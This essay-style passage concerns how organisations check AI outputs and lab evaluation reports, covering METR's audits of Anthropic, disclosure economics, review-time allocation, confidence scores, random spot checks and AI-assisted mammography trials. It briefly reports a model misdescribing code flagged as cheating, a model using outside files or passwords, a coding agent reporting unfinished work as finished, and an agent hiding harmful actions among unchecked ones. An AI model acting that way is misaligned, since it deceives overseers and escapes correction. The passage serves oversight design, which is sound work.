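Checking can also show that a model did better than its first score. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The final score was 49 out of 50. Someone had to work through the physics again to establish that several answers first marked wrong were right, and that the human solutions contained errors the model had found. If there had been four such answers, the uncorrected score would have been 45, and the model's apparent error rate would have been five times the true one. A reader who generally distrusts AI would have had no reason to question the original marks.

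The same kind of check can also show that the model was wrong. When peralice's automatic graders marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, the model's account of them was so convincing that the graders seemed to be at fault. A closer look showed that Fable's description of its code gave slightly different numbers from the ones in the code, and the difference mattered. In both cases the grader and the model disagreed, and only looking at the work could show which was right.

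### What repeating or auditing a test costs

Running the model is often the cheapest part of repeating a test. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes. A sandbox run that read 200,000 tokens and wrote 20,000 would cost $2.40. An earlier model, Mythos 5, used outside files or passwords in 39% of scenarios, so 50 runs of Fable 5.2, for $120, would be enough to confirm a fall to around 3%.

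A tester would need about 121,000 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between Mythos 5.2's 3.1% and Opus 5.5's 3.3%. The runs of Mythos alone would cost nearly $300,000, so it would be more sensible to treat the two rates as equal. Any test of these rates would also require the scenarios and permission to use Mythos, since Fable's safeguards might change the result.

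Checking answers to hard problems takes more resources than producing them. GPT-6 Astra's calculations in *TheoPhysEval* cost less than $3 each on average, so all 50 cost less than $150. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, so reworking all 50 from scratch could take up to 50 days of an expert's time. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong is much quicker and can correct a score that is too low, but it misses wrong answers that were marked right because they match an incorrect reference solution.

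Outside evaluators depend on the laboratory for access. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Its autumn study of AI research at Anthropic went much deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took about two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks, with some fifteen interviews. That is around 1,000 hours. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the models for free. Anthropic published the cards for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 just under ten weeks apart, so an audit this deep takes longer than the gap between those two models.

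The public may see little of the evidence behind an evaluation report. METR discloses at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help its competitors, and METR could share its main conclusions freely. But readers still have to take METR's word for much of how it reached those conclusions.

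*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, without qualification. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, METR has too few people for the job, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but they don't show that its reviews are useless, and METR's findings suggest they aren't.

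### What outside reviewers found

METR's reviewers have tended to agree with Anthropic's conclusions but criticise its arguments. They accepted that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought the February report didn't establish this, and they would probably have disagreed if they had relied on it alone. METR's own test results persuaded them, as did the lack of any credible sign, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field. A reader who distrusted the report by default would have reached the wrong conclusion, but trusting it by default would have meant accepting an argument that might fail for the next model.

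METR (2026) also found a plain mistake. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 employees it surveyed believed the model met the threshold. Five had at first given other answers, and Anthropic had followed up with them individually. One never directly answered the question, and Anthropic miscounted the missing response as a negative one. After the follow-ups, the correct count was 15 out of 16 employees saying the model did not meet the threshold. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, and published its review of the original alongside an updated review.

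Preparing for an audit can turn up problems before the auditor reads anything. After the tests that accidentally had internet access, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found a fourth while assembling material for METR, in transcripts that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had a model review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as serious. It would have been reasonable to doubt the first search, but only the request for files revealed what it had missed.

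Some errors are discovered without an audit. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and the next day removed a quotation that had actually come from Opus 4.6. It also corrected its account of an outside group's findings and listed both changes at the front of the card.

### Whether careful reporting pays

Critics of default distrust can argue that it removes the reward for honest reporting. Suppose half of all laboratories test carefully and reach the right conclusion 95% of the time, while the other half are careless and manage 65%. A reader who treats every report alike should expect 80% of them to be right. Careful testing takes money and weeks of work, but this reader believes a careful laboratory no more than a careless one. If laboratories cared only about being believed, the careful ones would stop testing carefully, the average would fall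 to 65%, and readers would have good reason to be even more suspicious. George Akerlof described the same spiral in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), where owners of good used cars stop selling because buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. The effect is unlikely to be that strong for laboratories, because they use the models themselves and so have other reasons to test carefully.

Economists have also shown how scepticism can encourage disclosure. In separate papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered sellers who can stay silent but can't lie. If buyers assume the worst about anyone who stays silent, the seller with the best product discloses its quality. The next best then has to disclose too, to avoid being mistaken for a worse one, and so on down to the worst. This only works if buyers believe what sellers disclose. If readers of evaluation reports discount published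 results as heavily as missing ones, this incentive to publish disappears.

The result weakens if readers don't know whether a laboratory ran a test at all, as Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose that scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely, and that a laboratory has run the test with probability p. It will then keep quiet about any score below

t = 100 × [√(1 − p) − (1 − p)] / p.

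If p is 75%, t is 33. Laboratories with scores below 33 don't publish them, and readers can't tell these laboratories from ones that never ran the test. Readers' best guess of a silent laboratory's score is also 33, so a laboratory with a lower score gains nothing by publishing it. If p rises to 90%, t falls to 24. Requiring laboratories to list every test they run would therefore lead them to publish some bad results, even if nobody repeated the tests.

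Readers may not be sceptical enough when a report leaves something out. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, 2021) describes laboratory experiments in which people with unfavourable information tended to withhold it, and many of the people they withheld it from underestimated how bad it was unless they got repeated feedback.

The main reply to the incentive argument is that trust without audits rewards selective reporting. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs. If a laboratory tests it in five batches of 50 runs and publishes only the best batch, the published rate will be about 5% on average, even though every run in that batch is genuine. Readers who take the report at face value will give this laboratory more credit than they give a rival that published all 250 runs, so trust can penalize careful reporting just as uniform distrust does.

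Occasional audits can change that if the consequences of being caught are bad enough. If an auditor examines one claim in ten and finds half of the omissions in those claims, each omission has a 5% chance of being caught. Leaving out a bad result then benefits the laboratory on average unless the harm from being caught is more than 20 times the gain. The auditor also has to be free to report what it finds. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the February report, but it let METR tell people that the review was under way, so readers could at least have noticed if it had never appeared.

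How much a laboratory loses when it is caught hiding a bad result depends partly on how much readers trusted its reports beforehand. Readers who already give every report the least possible credit cannot penalize the laboratory by trusting it less.

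## Choosing which outputs to check, and how closely

A reviewer of AI drafts rarely has time to check everything thoroughly, so she has to choose what to check closely. A verification-first rule removes that choice by requiring the same check for every output. She could instead focus on the outputs most likely to be wrong, or on those with low confidence scores. She could also check some at random and use software for the checks it can do. These methods work best in combination.

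### Dividing 300 minutes among 100 letters

Suppose the housing charity's reviewer has 300 minutes for 100 letters. Ten letters state a deadline, and 20% of such letters contain an error. The other 90 are routine, and 1% of routine letters contain an error, so the queue holds 2.9 errors on average. Every error does the same harm, and finding one takes five minutes on average.

If she spends three minutes on each letter, Lijo's search formula implies that she misses about 1.6 errors. She misses fewer if she spends each minute on the letter most likely to contain an error she hasn't found, so she starts with the deadline letters. After 15 minutes on each of them, the chance that it still contains an error has fallen from 20% to 1%, the same as for an unread routine letter. She then divides the other 150 minutes equally among all 100 letters. Each deadline letter gets about 16.5 minutes in total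 and each routine letter about 1.5, and she misses about 0.74 errors.

To do as well by giving every letter the same check, she would need 6.8 minutes per letter, or more than 11 hours in total. If a missed error wastes 600 minutes, as in the earlier example, she could even stop after about 233 minutes, when every letter has reached the 0.85% threshold below which more reading isn't worthwhile.

All this depends on knowing which ten letters are risky. The table shows how many errors go undetected when the ranking puts all, half or none of the risky letters in the group that gets the longer check.

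| Minutes per letter (ten ranked risky / the rest) | All ten ranked correctly | Five ranked correctly | None ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 16.5 / 1.5 | 0.74 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 30 / 0 | 0.90 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

The unequal division beats equal checking only if at least four of the ten risky letters are in the group that gets the closer check. Choosing that group of ten at random would put one risky letter in it on average, and about 1.9 errors would go undetected, so using a ranking no better than chance is worse than checking all the letters equally. Leaving the routine letters unread does worse than the 16.5/1.5 division in every column.

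Dividing the checking unequally can work better than equal checking even if the reviewer misjudges the error rates quite badly, provided she is right about which letters are riskier. If routine letters had an error rate of 5% instead of 1%, the unequal division would still be slightly better. It becomes worse only when their true rate is above about 6%.

### What makes an output worth checking

The kind of task is often a good guide to risk. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four AI models on six kinds of document work from financial services. The models made no errors when copying fixed details out of fund documents, but only 80% of their answers were right when they had to reconcile a balance with a list of transactions. From these results alone, a firm could move its reviewers from the copied details to the balances.

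The answers most likely to be wrong aren't always the ones most worth a reviewer's time. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose a score that multiplies the chance that an answer is wrong by the harm it would do and by how easily someone could correct it, then divides by the effort needed to review it. They tested the score on 720 answers, half of them wrong, of which only 144 could be reviewed. Nearly all the answers selected were wrong, whether they were ranked by risk alone or by the full score. The available evidence was enough to correct about 43 of the answers selected by risk alone and about 102 of those selected by the full score.

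The full score also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because those were harder to correct. Park and colleagues give no credit for stopping a wrong answer that nobody can correct, which seems a mistake for the charity's purposes. Holding back a letter with a doubtful deadline protects the tenant even if the reviewer can't find the right date. It makes sense to rank letters that could do similar harm by how easy they are to correct, but a dangerous letter shouldn't rank lower because it is hard to correct. The researchers also created the errors and chose the weights, so the size of the gain may be different in real work.

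### Using the model's confidence

A model can attach a confidence score to each answer so that a reviewer can start with the least certain ones. Ahuja measured how much this reduces checking. Each model worked in three set-ups, for 72 configurations across the six tasks. In the first, the model only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a source passage for each answer, state its confidence, and decline to answer if the document gave no support. The third added a second pass, in which the model compared its work with the source.

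Ahuja then calculated what share of the output a person would have to review to leave errors in no more than 1% of it. Ahuja set the cut-off using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

| Set-up | Right answers | Share to review | Error limit held | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Sources and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
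| Sources, confidence and self-check | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

Asking for sources and confidence halved the review burden by giving the reviewer some basis for choosing what to skip, but it did not make the answers more accurate. The 100% figure for plain output partly reflects Ahuja's assumption that a reviewer without confidence scores has nothing to sort by. A reviewer who skipped the copied details and read the balances would have had less to check.

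The failures matter more than the savings for anyone who has promised to keep errors below a limit. Too many errors got through in three of 20 configurations with sources and confidence. Ahuja describes the self-checking set-up as the only one that fails to hold the limit, but it failed in only one more configuration than the set-up without self-checking, which is too small a difference to mean much. Its 44% is also lower than the 47% that Ahuja calculates as the minimum for someone who already knew where the errors were, probably because the cut-off let reviewers skip work they should have read.

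Confidence scores are also more useful for some tasks than others. For summaries of real company filings, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one only 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Reviewers who used those scores to decide which parts of a summary to skip would have been choosing almost at random.

Confident mistakes are the hardest to find this way. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested ways of choosing which AI answers to financial questions a person should review. When the person could review 20% of the answers, methods that used only the model's output caught between 7% and 25% of the confident wrong answers, while choosing at random would have caught 20%. Methods that used signals from inside the model caught 26% to 40%, but a charity that rents a model from a lab usually can't see those signals.

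An organisation has to check answers to find out whether a model's confidence scores are reliable. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that without known right answers, no method can guarantee an accurate assessment, including asking another model to judge. It also proves that a meaningful test of the scores needs more checked answers as the model improves. The number must grow at least with the inverse square of the error rate, so halving the error rate requires about four times as many.

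Once the scores have passed such a test, choosing a cut-off is simple. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of AI content moderation, sets it much as Deming did for factory parts, by weighing the cost of a review against the harm from a mistake. It also counts the correct decisions that people reviewed needlessly, which many tests of such systems leave out.

### Checks a machine can run

Software can check some things on every output with almost no effort. It can confirm that a quoted passage appears in the source, add up a column of figures, or run a program's tests. Running the same input three times and looking for differences also takes little effort, according to Ahuja. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends giving each check to the simplest mechanism that can do it. Jarmak also shows why the agent's own report isn't enough. In a set of 1,750 coding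 runs, one model submitted finished work every time, but only 44% passed an independent test.

Verification works best in mathematics. A proof written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, either passes or fails, so nobody has to read it line by line to know whether it is valid. People still have to check that it proves the theorem they wanted. Fahn and Li, of the University of Hong Kong, contrast this with strategy, policy analysis and most other office work, where no such test exists. They also warn that people check less carefully when they believe software has already checked, though they don't name the studies behind this.

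In the charity's queue, the software's benefit depends heavily on which letters it covers. Suppose a program catches half of the errors in the ten deadline letters before the reviewer starts. If she then divides her time in the best way, escaped errors fall only from 0.74 to 0.69, because nine-tenths of the errors that had been escaping were in routine letters. A program that catches half of the errors in all 100 letters lowers the figure to 0.37. If she pays less attention as a result, and takes twice as long to find each remaining error, about 0.58 escape, so the program still helps but more than half of its benefit is lost.

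Machine checks can also be wrong. Ahuja's software flagged some cited passages as missing from the filings, but 20% of these flags were errors caused by converting the files to another format. Under a strict rule, someone would have rejected those citations even though they were sound.

An error in the answer key was harder to notice. One task was to classify a client under financial regulations, and the key said that the client met size thresholds when its figures fell below all of them. Two models lost marks for the right answer, while a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. All four of Ahuja's layers of automatic verification passed, and Ahuja found the mistake only by investigating an implausible result. Software compares an output with a standard, so somebody has to check the standard as well.

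### One radiologist or two

The best evidence for checking some outputs more closely than others comes from breast screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial compared this with using AI to set how many radiologists read each one.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported reading of their screening examinations between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas on examinations with scores of 8 or more, and the radiologists were supposed to look at these marks only after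 reading the images themselves.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women called back | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms. The last row comes from the final results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026). An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, so the number of them is a good measure of what screening missed. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other.

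Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "Fewer missed cancer cases". There were fewer interval cancers with AI-supported reading, but the difference could easily be chance (ratio 0.88, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial does show that AI-supported reading is unlikely to produce many more interval cancers, since the upper limit of the confidence interval is an 18% increase and the researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20%.

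The software ranked the examinations well, which the example of the letters suggests is essential. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that, in earlier studies of the same software, examinations with a score of 10 included 87% to 90% of the cancers that screening detected, but only 45% of the interval cancers, which appeared later. The other interval cancers had received lower scores, so it was important that a radiologist still looked at every image.

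MASAI can't show how much of the improvement came from choosing the number of readers. Removing a second reader shouldn't by itself help anyone find more cancers, so the extra detections probably came from the AI's marks and scores. Radiologists could see the scores, and the researchers hoped this would make them more alert when cancer was likely and less inclined to call women back when it wasn't. The trial also counted readings rather than minutes, and it used one AI product in one region. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes other prospective trials with smaller gains in detection, of about 4% and 14%, though these used AI in different ways. In November, England launched a much larger trial, which will involve nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

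A Spanish trial went further and let the AI clear low-risk examinations without a human reading them. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), researchers applied this method and standard double reading to the same 31,301 women. The AI method reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and increased cancer detection by 15.2%. But it also increased the number of women called back by 14.8%, more than the researchers had agreed to accept. The workload and detection figures alone would have made the method look like a complete success.

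*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a similar potential saving in an analysis of 30,724 past Norwegian examinations. Sending only high-risk examinations to a radiologist would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Whether missing those cancers is acceptable depends on what radiologists would do with the time saved.

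### Why some checks must be random

If the charity's reviewer reads only deadline letters, she will find errors only in those, and her records will seem to confirm that the other letters are safe. Even if she spends 90 seconds on each routine letter, she will find only about a quarter of the errors there, so a month with few discoveries could mean that routine letters are reliable or that she is reading them too quickly.

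She can test whether the ranking is still reliable by thoroughly checking a few routine letters. Suppose she picks two a day at random and spends 20 minutes on each, which is enough to find 98% of errors. This takes 40 of her 300 minutes, but the number of errors she misses rises only from 0.74 to 0.78 a day. After 20 working days, she will have checked 40 routine letters this way. If the error rate among routine letters is still 1%, she has a 6% chance of finding errors in two or more of the 40. If the rate has risen to 10%, the chance is about 92%. Finding errors in two letters in a month would therefore be a good reason to stop trusting the ranking.

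Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, turn this idea into a rule that adjusts itself. A person checks every output with a confidence score below a threshold, plus a random few above it. The organisation chooses what share of the AI's errors may go unchecked, say 10%, and the chance of a spot check above the threshold, say 5%. The threshold rises when a spot check finds an error, so people check more, and falls slightly when a routine check finds one. With these settings, the rise is 170 times as large as the fall, because each error that a spot check finds represents about 20 that nobody looked at.

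The method works even if the confidence scores are useless, because bad scores push the threshold up and create more checking. It also works if the AI's behaviour changes in response to earlier audits. On average, the share of errors that go unchecked differs from the target by no more than

(1/η + 1/γ) / n,

where γ is the chance of a spot check, η sets how far the threshold moves, and n is the number of errors the AI makes. The weakness is n. If γ and η are both 0.05, the AI has to make 800 errors before the formula guarantees a result within five percentage points of the target. At 2.9 errors a day, that would take the charity more than a working year. The rule may do much better than its guarantee, but Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak when errors are rare. They also assume that a person who checks an output always finds the error, which the experiments on human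 reviewers give little reason to believe.

A small random sample will probably reveal a widespread problem but can easily miss a rare one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes regular audits of whether researchers still understand work that AI has done for them. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including a failure. The chance falls to 58% if one in 20 would fail and to 16% if one in 100 would.

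The same problem arises within a single long document. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) finds that partial checks reveal least when a text is mostly right but contains a few errors, and recommends either checking more claims as texts get longer or limiting their length. If two of 50 statements in a report are wrong, checking ten at random misses both 64% of the time. With two errors in 100 statements, that rises to 81%.

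### When to check everything equally

Checking some outputs more closely than others helps only if the reviewer can reliably tell which are more likely to be wrong. With a new model, or a new kind of letter, the charity doesn't yet know where the errors are. If every letter seems equally likely to be wrong, the reviewer can do no better than divide the time equally. The same is true if the error rate is as high as 20% across all 100 letters. No letter would then deserve less attention than the others, but spending three minutes on each would still let 11 errors through, so the charity would need more reviewers or a better tool.

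Checking should also be more equal when errors could cause very serious or irreversible harm. If a missed error loses 600 minutes, the best check takes about 16 minutes for a deadline letter and less than one for a routine letter. If it loses 60,000 minutes, the best checks take about 39 and 24 minutes respectively. When the harm can't be undone, as with a wrongful eviction, it makes no sense to convert it into minutes, and the charity should fully check every letter that could cause it. The same reasoning supports asking a person about an agent's plan and its irreversible steps.

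The calculation also treats errors as independent, but one fault can affect many outputs at once. An update to the model might put an old phone number or a repealed rule into all 90 routine letters. After any change to the model, the manager should therefore hold the whole batch and return to equal checking. This needn't last long, because if a fault affects 30% of the letters, thorough checks of ten random ones have about a 97% chance of finding it. Finding a fault that affects 1% would take far more checks.

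If an AI agent can learn which actions go unchecked, a fixed ranking would let it hide harmful actions among them, whereas it can't predict random checks. But if only 5% of actions are checked at random, an agent could take 13 harmful actions and still have a slightly better than even chance that none of them was checked. That may be tolerable for misfiled letters, because the spot checks will reveal the pattern in time. If one action could do serious damage, a person should review every action of that kind, or an enforced block should prevent it.

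Nobody needs to choose which outputs to check when checking them takes almost no effort. Software should check every proof that Lean can verify and every citation that a program can look up in a reliable database.

### Setting and revising a rule

A manager could introduce an unequal rule in five steps.

1. Group the outputs by something visible before anyone reads them, such as whether a letter states a deadline. Check everything equally at first, and audit at least 60 random outputs of each kind thoroughly. Sixty audits without an error show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. At 20 minutes each, they take 20 hours.
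2. Estimate the loss from an escaped error and from a rejected sound output. List the outputs that always need a full check and the checks that software can run on everything.
3. Divide the remaining time according to the error rates, after setting some aside for random audits.
4. Test the new rule against the old one, with a stopping point agreed in advance. In MASAI, Lång and colleagues reviewed the results after 80,000 women had joined, and the AI group had to show more than three detected cancers per 1,000 women for the trial to count as safe. The rate was 6.1.
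5. Return to equal checking when the model changes or the audits find more errors than expected. Only a long clean record, such as the 352 audits in the earlier example, can justify not checking a kind of output at all. At 40 audits a month, that takes about nine months.

The test in step 4 would require auditing roughly 2,500 letters under each rule to show that the new one lets 0.74 errors escape per 100 letters instead of 1.6. Planting errors would be quicker. The reviewer should find about 96% of those planted in deadline letters under the new rule and 45% under the old one, and 20 such letters under each rule would be enough to reveal that gap. She is likely to do worse on routine letters under the new rule, finding 26% of planted errors instead of 45%, and the manager ought to know that before agreeing to the change.

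Five figures are worth recording for each kind of output.

| Figure | How to get it |
|---|---|
| Error rate before review | Thorough audits of random drafts |
| Escaped errors | Audits of approved outputs, and complaints |
| Share of planted errors found | Drafts with known errors in the queue |
| Correct outputs rejected | A second person's blind rereading of rejected drafts, and known sound drafts in the queue |
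| Minutes spent and outputs still waiting | Time records |

The number of correct outputs rejected is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose the charity's reviewer rejects 12 letters a day, and a colleague who rereads them without knowing her verdicts finds that nine were sound. She is discarding about 9% of the sound letters. Rewriting those nine at 90 minutes each would take 13.5 hours, compared with the five hours she has to review the whole queue.
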